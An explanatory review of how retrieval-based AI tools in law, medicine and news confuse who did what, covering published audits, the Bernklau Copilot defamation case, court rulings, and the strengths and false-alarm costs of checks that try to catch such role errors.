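In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues carried out the best-known audit of legal research tools that answer from retrieved documents. They tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

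The researchers compiled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test so they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. Some were bar exam questions, some concerned points on which courts disagree, and some contained a false premise. Three people with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. A fourth regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed in 85.4% of cases.

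An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or cited nothing for its main claims. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns and leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
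|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so often gave no usable answer. When it gave one, it was wrong almost half the time.

The graders counted an answer as hallucinated even when the tool accurately reported a ruling that a higher court had since overturned, so these rates don't measure how often the tools departed from the supplied documents.

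Magesh and colleagues name the failure to distinguish between legal actors as one of the tools' basic weaknesses. In one answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker, Linden Research. In another answer, the tool cited a ruling as recognising that a federal statute was unconstitutional, but the defendant had made that argument and the court had rejected it.

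The second error has the same form as turning "Harlow alleged that Brent hid losses" into "Brent hid losses". It is worse because the tool also gave the claim the authority of a court, so a lawyer who relied on it would be citing the losing side's argument as law.

A closely related error is confusing one court with another. Westlaw's tool credited the Supreme Court of Alaska with the view that people shouldn't recover certain losses for emotional damage after a misdiagnosis, but that was the trial court's view, which the supreme court had reversed. Of the ten Westlaw hallucinations that the researchers published as examples, five credit a court or a case with something that a defendant, a lower court or an overruled panel of judges had said or decided. The researchers chose the examples as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

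Such an estimate would not take long. Three tools each answered 202 questions, which at these rates gives roughly 135 hallucinated answers. The researchers promised to release the answers and their labels, and with those a lawyer could sort the hallucinated answers by whether the error was about who said or decided something.

The audit gives some idea of the causes. The researchers compared the answers with the documents that each tool listed as retrieved, although the tools did not list the exact passages that the model received. Errors of reasoning contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, 49% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 28% of those from Lexis+ AI. The *Second Life* answer belongs in this group because the tool found and cited a passage that made it clear who had made the announcement, but the model misread it. But the group also includes misreadings that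 have nothing to do with roles.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI. In a separate example, the researchers asked the tool for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had decided. The researchers think the search matched the invented judge with the plaintiff, William Luther, in a short document that used the word "judge" nine times. LexisNexis had promised citations free of hallucination, and in a narrow sense this one was, because its link led to a real case.

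### How far the Stanford figures still hold

The companies disputed the findings of the researchers, most of whom worked at Stanford. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters pointed to unpublished internal tests with a lower hallucination rate. The company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the first version of the study came out.

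A fairer objection is that the questions were deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, not to estimate how often lawyers get a wrong answer. Another objection is that the tests took place between March and May 2024, and both companies have since released new products. The peer-reviewed version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), still describes the same tools.

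Later audits of legal tools have used different questions and measures, so they can't show whether the tools have improved. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers had compiled by hand. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 83% for STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build.

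Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw's produced far too many false positives (596), while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws it should have found. The test may explain part of the gap, because Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question and the researchers had to cut the background information. The government survey also had gaps, and when the researchers checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 turned out to be correct, which raised its accuracy to 92%. They didn't check the commercial tools' answers as thoroughly, although in a smaller sample only 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw's tool were correct.

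Some of the errors resemble citing evidence about the wrong drug. When asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes for 20 states, in some cases citing laws that allow deductions for child support. The audit also counted two wrong-entity errors, in which STARA answered a question about one state by citing another state's law. But this count covers only one kind of mix-up, and only among STARA's false positives. Yes-or-no questions about what a law permits also can't reveal whether a tool confuses the parties to a case.

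*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, reported much more favourable results. It tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions from law firms. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing which product had written it. Accuracy, which required a correct answer with no incorrect elements, ranged from 78% to 81%. On a combined score that also covered source quality, the AI products got 74–78% and lawyers working without AI got 69%.

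The graders scored overall accuracy and didn't count role errors separately. The results don't include the companies in the Stanford audit. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but then didn't want its results published.

### What reaches the courts

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows what can happen when nobody catches an error in time. It concerns a brief that a lawyer drafted with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. The client, John Farris, was appealing the longer sentence he received for leading others in drug trafficking. The brief quoted an earlier case, *United States v. Anthony*, as saying there was no evidence the defendant had "directed or supervised anyone else".

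The *Anthony* case exists, but the quotation doesn't appear in it, and the defendant in that case had conceded that he was a director and supervisor. The brief was wrong about who did what on the point the appeal depended on. It also misreported another case, in which the court had upheld a similar sentence, not reversed it. The lawyer had spent six hours adding to the AI draft and admitted he hadn't properly checked it. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

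A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same weakness, saying that the Westlaw and Lexis tools produce reasonable-sounding text but often cite cases that don't support it.

The number of known incidents is growing fast. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. We can't calculate an error rate from this count because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have written with AI. The count also depends on what judges and opponents notice. They can easily spot an invented case by looking it up, but they have to read a real case to notice that a filing attributes a statement in it to the wrong speaker.

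The categories in use also don't help to find role errors in these records. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, derived five types of citation error from real filings: a case that doesn't exist, a name that belongs to a different case, a wrong page number, an altered quotation and misrepresented content. A litigant's argument presented as the court's decision would fall under misrepresented content, along with every other claim the cited case doesn't support.

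### Medical answers and visit notes

SourceCheckup, an automatic audit that a Stanford team published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources that models cite for medical claims support them. The researchers asked seven models 800 medical questions and examined about 58,000 statement-source pairs. GPT-4o judged each pair, and its verdicts matched the consensus of doctors 88% of the time. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The audit checked only whether the source supported the statement, so evidence about the wrong drug would count as unsupported but wouldn't be reported separately.

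*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest evaluation by human experts. It tested a RAG system that the researchers built from components common in medical research, not a deployed product. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without retrieved passages, which gave 800 responses. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about these responses.

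Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received, and 41% of the passages it cited were relevant. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that the experts considered factual fell by up to 6%. That drop is hard to interpret because the experts often disagreed about factuality. Their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for the simpler task of matching citations to passages.

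The many expert judgements do not provide a good estimate of role errors, because the experts never had to say what kind of error a statement contained. They judged whether passages were relevant, which ones the model had cited, whether statements were true and whether the answer covered the essential points. The questions also concerned general medical knowledge, such as how to treat a condition, so the roles in the answers belong mostly to drugs and diseases rather than people.

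Suppose a patient sees her doctor with her daughter, and the daughter mentions having stopped taking a blood thinner herself last year. If an AI system writing up the visit records that the patient stopped taking it, the drug, the action and the date are correct, but the person is wrong. A doctor who trusted the note could prescribe the wrong treatment. The experts' labels in Kim and colleagues' evaluation wouldn't reveal this error, because experts can't tell from medical knowledge which of two people stopped taking a drug. Someone would have to compare the note with a recording of the visit.

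Evaluations in real clinics are rare. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 studies of health care systems that answer from retrieved evidence, found that 140 had tested their systems only offline, outside clinical work. The other 17 involved a deployed system, a prospective trial or a test within clinicians' workflow. Only 41 of the 157 measured whether answers were faithful to the evidence, and 22 checked the evidence in fine detail. Caruzzo and colleagues' study is therefore unusual in measuring a deployed system and in counting one kind of wrong-entity error, evidence about the wrong drug, separately.

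### News assistants

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools can identify the source of a news article. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), two researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

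The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, even though the researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave confident wrong answers more often than the free ones.

Naming the wrong publisher is a kind of wrong-entity error, since it credits one newsroom's work to another. But the test didn't cover what the articles said. A tool could identify every article correctly and still reverse the parties to a lawsuit when summarising one, and a tool that identified articles poorly might summarise an article accurately when given the right one.

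For a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. An answer that credited a statement to the wrong politician could count in either category. Because these categories also include many other faults, such as missing links and outdated facts, neither percentage measures how often the assistants got wrong who did what.

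AI can also attribute its own words to a real person. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that the *New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The quotation named the right person, and he may well have held those views, but he hadn't said those words. Readers can't tell a summary from a quotation when it appears in quotation marks.

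### The reporter whom Copilot accused of his subjects' crimes

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years reporting on trials. In 2024 he typed his name and his town, Tübingen, into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the chatbot replied that a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau had been charged with abusing children and people in his care, and had confessed in court and shown remorse.

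Other answers described him as an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a man who cheated widows. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, one version described him as an unscrupulous undertaker who exploited grieving women. Copilot also produced a statement of regret that someone with such a criminal past had a family. It supplied his full address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

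All of these people existed, but they were defendants in cases that Bernklau had covered. In logical notation, his articles contained claims of the form

reported(Bernklau, abused(the defendant, children))

and Copilot's answer was

abused(Bernklau, children)

This is a wrong-entity error, like accusing Okoye of taking the missing funds. Bernklau reported the events, but Copilot gave him the role of the person he was reporting on.

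The details support this explanation. In a video report on alugha, Bernklau recalled that another answer described him as a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record who had escaped and taken a hostage. The ages 37 and 54 can't belong to the same man, so Copilot had evidently kept the details of different defendants and attached Bernklau's name to each.

German newspapers usually withhold defendants' names, which may have made the mistake more likely. An article might refer to "the 54-year-old" throughout and give only one full name, the reporter's in the byline. A system trying to match a name to the crime would then find only Bernklau's. The case shows that a widely used product made this error, but it isn't clear whether Copilot misread articles it had just retrieved or repeated associations from its training.

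Bernklau filed a criminal complaint about the answers, but the authorities rejected it because they could not identify a real person as the author. An official from Bavaria's data protection office then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared, but Copilot was making them again a few days later. Heise online points out that the same thing could happen to lawyers, judges and anyone else whose name often appears alongside other people's crimes because of their work.

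### Who is responsible for a misplaced accusation?

A German court has since held Google responsible for a similar error. In January 2026, a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary found that Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, connected them with fraud, including luring customers into subscriptions and changing their names to avoid detection. The overview included a citation to a real article, but the publishers said the article was about other companies, with which they had no connection.

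Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that customers had complained about the publishers online. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own content and ordered the company to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. By then the overview had changed, and later versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This suggests that the system could tell them apart once something had drawn attention to the difference.

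Courts elsewhere may see such cases differently. ChatGPT once stated that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit, though he was never a party to it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, but a court in the state of Georgia ruled for the company in May 2025 (Cleary Gottlieb, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output*, 2025).

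These cases don't help to estimate how often the error occurs, because the people who sue have searched for their own names, found something seriously damaging and been able to afford a lawyer. If an AI summary credits someone's work to a colleague, that person may never find out and will probably never go to court.

### Why companies publish so few audits

Systems used inside companies, where employees ask about contracts, complaints and meetings, may need this kind of audit most. Outsiders can't test them, and their owners have several reasons not to publish results.

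Confidentiality is an obvious obstacle to verifying an audit. A law firm would have to release its clients' documents along with the answers to let others check its grading. If it published only a final score, nobody could check what it had counted as an error.

A proper audit also takes a lot of work, because someone has to read the source behind every claim. Magesh and colleagues had to paste each question into the tools by hand because LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access. Afane and colleagues judged a full manual review of the false positives from Westlaw's tool too burdensome, even though the answers were only yes or no.

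Vendors risk more from a bad result than they could gain from a good one. If companies can withdraw from a comparison after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the market look better than it is. Rulings like the one in Munich could make firms even more cautious, because an internal audit that found false accusations would show that the company knew about them. But a company that has looked for such errors and fixed them would be in a better position than one that never looked.

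Audit results also go out of date quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes existing studies of legal AI as snapshots of particular tools on particular tasks, produced slowly in a fast-changing field. A firm that spends six months on an audit might be using a different model by the end of it.

### From public tools to a company's own files

Without published audits of internal systems, a company might use the results for public tools as a guide. But internal systems differ from public tools in ways that could make them either more or less reliable.

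A company's own system has an easier task in some ways. It searches a limited collection instead of the whole web, so it is less likely to retrieve a misleading page about someone with the same name. The developer can instruct it to answer only from the documents and to decline when they don't contain the answer. The model has learned nothing about most people in the files, so it can't default to their usual role as it might with a famous person. Auditors also often choose difficult questions, whereas many questions at work are simple.

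Other differences make role errors more likely. The same parties recur across a company's files, as buyer in one contract and seller in the next, which makes the right passage harder to find. Internal documents also leave more implicit. In a meeting transcript, one person might say "I'll send it to her by Friday" and another might reply "No, let me do that", so the system has to infer who promised what to whom. If the software that labels the voices has confused the two speakers, even a summary faithful to the transcript will assign the task to the wrong person.

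Errors are also harder to detect in workplace systems. Bernklau knew at once that he hadn't committed any crimes, and the Munich publishers knew which companies they owned. But an employee who asks a system who approved a payment three years ago usually doesn't know the answer. If the system names the wrong manager and cites a real email, the answer may look convincing, and the manager may never see it.

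A company's own system may have a higher or lower error rate than a public audit reports, so the kinds of mistake an audit finds are a better guide than its percentages. Based on the Stanford audit, a law firm could test whether its system separates arguments from rulings. Based on Bernklau's case, a newspaper could test what its archive search returns about its own reporters. Each test needs only a few dozen questions to which the staff already know the answers.

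## Whether checks can catch role errors before the answer is shown

Suppose a system has retrieved the Harlow sentence, written "Brent sued Harlow" and added a valid citation, but nobody has seen the answer yet. If a check detects the error, the system can still rewrite the answer, withhold it or add a warning. A useful check has to be right about this particular claim and also let correct answers through.

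The table shows how seven kinds of check should handle this claim and a correct one that names the parties in the same order.

| Check | What it compares | "Brent sued Harlow" | "Brent was sued by Harlow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Share of the claim's words found in the source | Accepts (100%) | Lower score (60%) |
| Presence of names | Whether each name occurs in the source | Accepts | Accepts |
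| Entity attribution | Whether the cited passage is about the party named | Accepts | Accepts |
| Entailment model | Whether the claim follows from the source | Rejects, if it takes account of word order | Accepts, if it can handle the passive |
| Model judge | The same, following written instructions | Rejects, if it reads the source correctly | Accepts, if it reads the source correctly |
| Relation comparison | Who fills each position in each event | Rejects, if it extracts the relations correctly | Accepts, if it extracts the relations correctly |
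| Signals inside the model | Patterns in the model's internal state | Depends on the signal | Depends on the signal |

The first three checks can't catch a role swap even when they work perfectly. An entity-attribution check would catch the answer that attributed Harlow's lawsuit to Meyer, and it found nearly all such errors in the drug study by Caruzzo and colleagues. But the sentence about Harlow's lawsuit is also about Brent, so "Brent sued Harlow" would pass the check.

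### Entailment models and word order

An entailment model should reject "Brent sued Harlow" because the source doesn't support it. But two test sets from 2019 showed that models often relied on shared words instead. HANS paired sentences such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor". Models tended to label these pairs as entailment because, in their training data, a sentence made up of the premise's words usually did follow from the premise. PAWS tested models that judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, using pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Those models also did badly until researchers added similar pairs to the training data.

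*UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) shuffled the words of test sentences. Entailment models often gave the same labels as before, while people struggled with the shuffled text. A model that ignored word order would have to give "Harlow sued Brent" and "Brent sued Harlow" the same label. But most shuffled sentences are nonsense that no real answer would contain, so the test doesn't show how often a model misses a role reversal that is still grammatical.

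Training on PAWS pairs had helped, so an obvious remedy was to train checkers on deliberately damaged sentences. FactCC, also from 2019, did this for summaries. One of its methods replaces a name in a correct sentence with another name from the source, which could turn "Harlow sued Brent" into "Okoye sued Brent". This creates a wrong-entity error, but replacing one name at a time can't create a role swap. AMRFact (2023) converts a summary into a graph of who did what, changes the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. Its changes include exchanging the agent and the patient, which creates a role swap.

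Alfano and colleagues use a language model to create the errors. In their more successful method, the model rewrites a whole document so that it contradicts the original, then summarises the rewritten version. Each sentence of that summary becomes an example of an unfaithful claim about the original document. The checker generates an explanation with its verdict on each sentence, and only explanations that lead to the right verdict go into its training data.

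This training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on the English FRANK summaries from 75.0% to 86.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful text. Gemma 2 9B gained only 1.3 points, and the much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 87.5% without this training. Training on made-up errors therefore seems to help weak checkers most. The model that wrote the errors could choose what to contradict in each document, so the training data may have contained very few swaps. The scores also don't separate swaps from other errors.

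### Model judges as filters

Large general models are the other main option. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which return a verdict and a probability but no text. The study tested faithfulness on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth. People had marked at least one error in 943 of them. The table shows three of the six judges, with costs calculated from the published totals.

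| | GPT-6 Sol | Jev | Perplexity's decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, answers with one marked error | 91% | 71% | 57% |
| Caught, answers with only subtle errors | 78% | 55% | 42% |
| Sound answers wrongly flagged | 29% | 14% | 3% |
| Cost per 1,000 answers | $4.10 | $0.08 | $0.03 |
| Time per answer | 2.0 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |

An answer whose only error is reversing who sued whom would belong in the first row. That row's 91% covers every kind of error, and Liu and colleagues don't count swaps separately, so it can't be taken as the success rate on swaps. The row for answers with only subtle errors is less certain because it covers just 77 answers. Some of the "sound" answers that GPT-6 Sol flagged may contain errors the annotators missed.

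All three judges have about the same balanced accuracy, 82.5–82.7%. That score alone doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol flags nine times as many sound answers as Perplexity's model, while Perplexity's model misses five times as many bad ones. The cheaper model's balanced accuracy also depended heavily on which model had written the answer. It was 85% for answers by Llama 2 models but only 54% for answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on which GPT-6 Sol scored 80%. This suggests the cheaper model may work poorly with today's systems, which write better than any of these.

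Recent models read short sentences well, so a strong judge given only the Harlow sentence would probably reject "Brent sued Harlow". It might do better if it first wrote down who sued whom, but Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation. Long sources with several lawsuits between the same parties are harder.

Judges can also rely on what they learned in training instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers given to judges with different ones. The judges, including GPT-4o, often rejected answers that matched the replacement, and they lost more accuracy when the replacement was absurd than when it was plausible. The study tested replaced answers rather than exchanged roles, but if Brent were a company famous for suing its rivals, a judge might reject the correct "Harlow sued Brent" for the same reason that the answering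 model got it wrong.

Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its mistakes with a stated confidence of at least 90%. If a system showed verdicts at that confidence directly to users and sent only the rest to a person, most of these mistakes would reach users unchecked.

Combining judges works better if they make different mistakes. Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on only 4% of the RAGTruth answers. Liu and colleagues also let Perplexity's model decide most cases and passed the 20% it was least sure of to Jev. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, two points above GPT-6 Sol, at about 1% of the cost. *C2-Faith* (2026) likewise found little overlap between the errors that three judges missed, although its judges looked for faulty steps in chains of reasoning. The judge that caught the most errors also rejected 29.6% of the sound steps.

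### Comparing relations

Relation comparison addresses roles most directly. For the Harlow example, it has four steps:

1. Extract the relations from the source: sued(Harlow, Brent), told(Okoye, the regulator, missing funds) and auditor-of(Okoye, Brent).
2. Extract the relation from the answer: sued(Brent, Harlow).
3. Decide which names refer to the same person or company.
4. Look for a relation in the source with the same predicate and the same participant in each position. Here there is none, so the check flags the answer.

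The comparison in the last step is exact, but the earlier steps depend on a model that can mix up roles. If the model extracts 95% of relations correctly and its errors in the source and the answer are independent, both extractions are right in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases. The check would then wrongly flag up to a tenth of correct claims. The check also needs to recognise pairs such as "lent" and "borrowed", or it will flag correct paraphrases.

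*Diagnosing and Repairing Factual Errors in RAG under Budget Constraints* (Hashemifar, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that checks answers with both an entailment model and a knowledge graph, which is a database of known relations. The system uses the graph because entailment can miss an answer that names the right entities but swaps their roles. One model extracts relations from the answer, and the system compares them with the graph. If it finds a conflict, it treats the answer as wrong regardless of the entailment result. It then chooses one repair, such as rewording the question, reranking the passages or retrieving more of them, and runs the whole process again.

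On 2,000 claims to verify, two versions of the system raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.8% and 61.5%, but simply retrieving more passages every time raised it to 61.8%. On 1,000 questions that required several facts, the two versions raised the share of exactly correct answers from 36.2% to 39.8% and 40.4%, while retrieving more passages raised it to 40.6%. Hashemifar and colleagues did not measure how many swapped roles the comparison caught, so their reason for adding it is plausible but untested.

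Their system also compares the answer with the graph instead of the retrieved text. For a company's private files, someone would have to build the graph from those files, and any error in it would affect every later check. None of the repairs involves asking the model to reread who did what, so if it had the right passage and misread it, a second run might repeat the mistake.

### Signals from inside the model

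Some researchers look for signs of error in what a language model computes but does not show in its answer. These checks can require very little extra computation because they mostly reuse what the model has already computed. Whether a signal can catch role errors depends on what it measures.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a detector that runs while the model is writing. In its simplest form it gives each token a probability

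*p*ᵢ = σ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*)

where *h*ᵢ is the model's internal vector for token *i*, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A name, date or citation gets the highest score of any of its tokens. To create the training labels, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name and marked the ones it couldn't confirm.

The best version of Obeso and colleagues' method caught about 70% of invented entities in long answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. But a role error such as "Brent sued Harlow" contains only real names, so there is no invented entity to find. The researchers note that many errors are wrong relations between real entities, and that their method doesn't target these errors or contradictions of a supplied source.

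The model's attention offers a signal that does involve the source. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, used it to audit summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. For each word of the summary, their method adds up the attention to each source sentence and keeps the largest total:

*c*ₜ = maxⱼ Σᵢ∈Sⱼ *a*ₜ(*i*)

Here *a*ₜ(*i*) is the attention from summary token *t* to source token *i*, and *S*ⱼ is the set of tokens in source sentence *j*. A summary sentence whose attention is thinly spread gets a low score and goes to a clinician for review.

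The score separated faithful from unfaithful sentences at 0.77 for a model with medical training and 0.59 for a general one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the medical model, withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences raised the share that were faithful from 61.7% of all sentences to 72.6% of those remaining. By these figures, the method withheld about 490 of 1,150 unfaithful sentences, along with about 110 faithful ones.

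A score based on the model's attention probably misses role swaps. A model that writes "Brent sued Harlow" after misreading the Harlow sentence may well have concentrated its attention on that sentence. The score would then be high, because it measures whether the model drew on the sentence, not whether it read the sentence correctly. The same thing could happen if the patient's daughter stopped taking a drug and the summary says the patient did.

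A developer who can't see inside the answering model can instead have a second model read the finished answer, then examine the second model's internal state. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports scores of 0.879–0.894 for this method, mostly on RAGTruth, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The method did better than asking the second model directly for its opinion. It was much weaker, with an F1 score of only about 0.40, on answers from the two models that made the fewest errors, which had errors in about one answer in ten.

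Ravulapalli and colleagues target binding directly. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal state, for their test with eight pairs of names and actions. Their error signal is the probe's confidence, with a positive sign if the probe and the model agree and a negative sign if they disagree. If the same method worked for lawsuits, it would trigger a warning when the model wrote "Brent" but the probe's answer was "Harlow".

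Across 16 open models, the signal separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 on the same scale. But its advantage over entropy was only 0.025, which could be chance. Entropy is a standard measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it can be computed without a probe.

They also tried to repair the errors. When the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the model's internal state towards the probe's answer:

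*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · *u*

where *u* is a direction of length 1 from the model's answer towards the probe's, and *α* sets the size of the shift. Average accuracy on eight models rose by 16.8 percentage points. Weak models gained most, with one going from 32.3% to 75.2%. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, went only from 89.0% to 89.7%, because the method spoiled some correct answers while repairing wrong ones. Depending on the model, between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

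Restating the probe's answer in the prompt just before the question also helped, raising average accuracy across six models by 20.5 points, although the most accurate model got worse. Restating a random wrong answer lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, so a system that copies out facts before answering can become less accurate if it copies the wrong one.

These results come from artificial prompts with one-word answers from a fixed list of 25. In a real report, almost any name could be the answer, and the probe would need training for that. When a later instruction changed an earlier link, the probe also did little better than guessing among the listed actions. A report that named Harlow as the plaintiff and later said Meyer had taken over the case might cause the same difficulty.

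### How many false alarms are acceptable

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. The deployed medical system that Caruzzo and colleagues tested cited evidence about the wrong drug in 7.8% of cases, or 78 in 1,000. Suppose a check catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, roughly the rates that Obeso and colleagues achieved for invented entities. Then:

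- it catches 0.70 × 78 ≈ 55 errors
- it misses 78 − 55 = 23
- it wrongly flags 0.10 × 922 ≈ 92 sound answers

A person who reviewed all 147 flagged answers would find an error in about 37% of them. The next table repeats the calculation with each judge's overall rates on the RAGTruth answers, assuming those rates also hold for these errors.

| Check | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound answers flagged | Flags that are right |
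|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% caught, 10% false alarms | 55 | 23 | 92 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 73 | 5 | 266 | 22% |
| Jev | 62 | 16 | 133 | 32% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 53 | 25 | 30 | 64% |

Which of these is best depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If the system only adds a link labeled "check this against the source", GPT-6 Sol's 266 false alarms may be tolerable. If a lawyer has to review each one, they probably aren't, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully.

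In general, the share of flags that are right is

*pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

where *p* is the share of answers with an error, *R* is the share of errors caught and *F* is the share of sound answers flagged. If a better model makes errors in only 1% of answers, the check with 70% and 10% is right about one flag in 15. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to test its check again, even if the check itself hasn't changed.

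Longer answers also make false alarms more likely. If a check tests each claim separately and wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, it will flag at least one claim in about a third of 20-claim answers that contain no errors (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

A second judge can reduce the burden by reviewing the first one's flags. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, did this when testing a research prototype of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The test covered three models with three prompts each, and every combination produced 2,989 answers from passages known to be relevant. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, first accepted or flagged each answer. GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as errors.

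Ren puts the precision of the first pass at 0.36 to 0.57, which means 43% to 64% of its flags were false alarms. The published counts by cause imply better precision for most combinations of model and prompt, above 0.9 in one case. In those counts, 79 of the 169 flags for the assistant's own model with its original prompt were real errors. GPT-5 had to read only about 6% of that model's answers, so the second pass takes little compute.

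The second pass can only remove flags, so if Lynx accepts an answer that reverses two parties, GPT-5 never receives it. To estimate what the first pass had missed, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 accepted answers from each combination. Projecting the results to all answers gave error rates of 19% to 96%, compared with 1% to 7% from the two passes alone. Ren considers the higher figures unreliable because GPT-5 counted medically sound details as errors when they weren't in the three supplied passages. Those details are unsupported under a strict definition of faithfulness, so part of the difference comes from what counts as an error. Neither estimate counts role errors separately.

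Ren's experience also shows the risk of reusing a judge without testing it on the new task. The model gpt-oss-120b had agreed well with doctors when grading medical answers against a list of criteria, but it failed the tests for this task because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

### Checking before the error changes form

Some systems pass text through several models before anyone reads it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built one with four stages. The first model extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews the report without access to the filings. The researchers altered 346 figures after the first stage, then had GPT-4o look for suspicious claims in the output of each stage, also without the filings.

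| Output of | Altered figures detected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| First stage (extraction) | 72.0% |
| Second stage (calculation) | 60.4% |
| Third stage (writing) | 53.2% |
| Fourth stage (review) | 50.9% |

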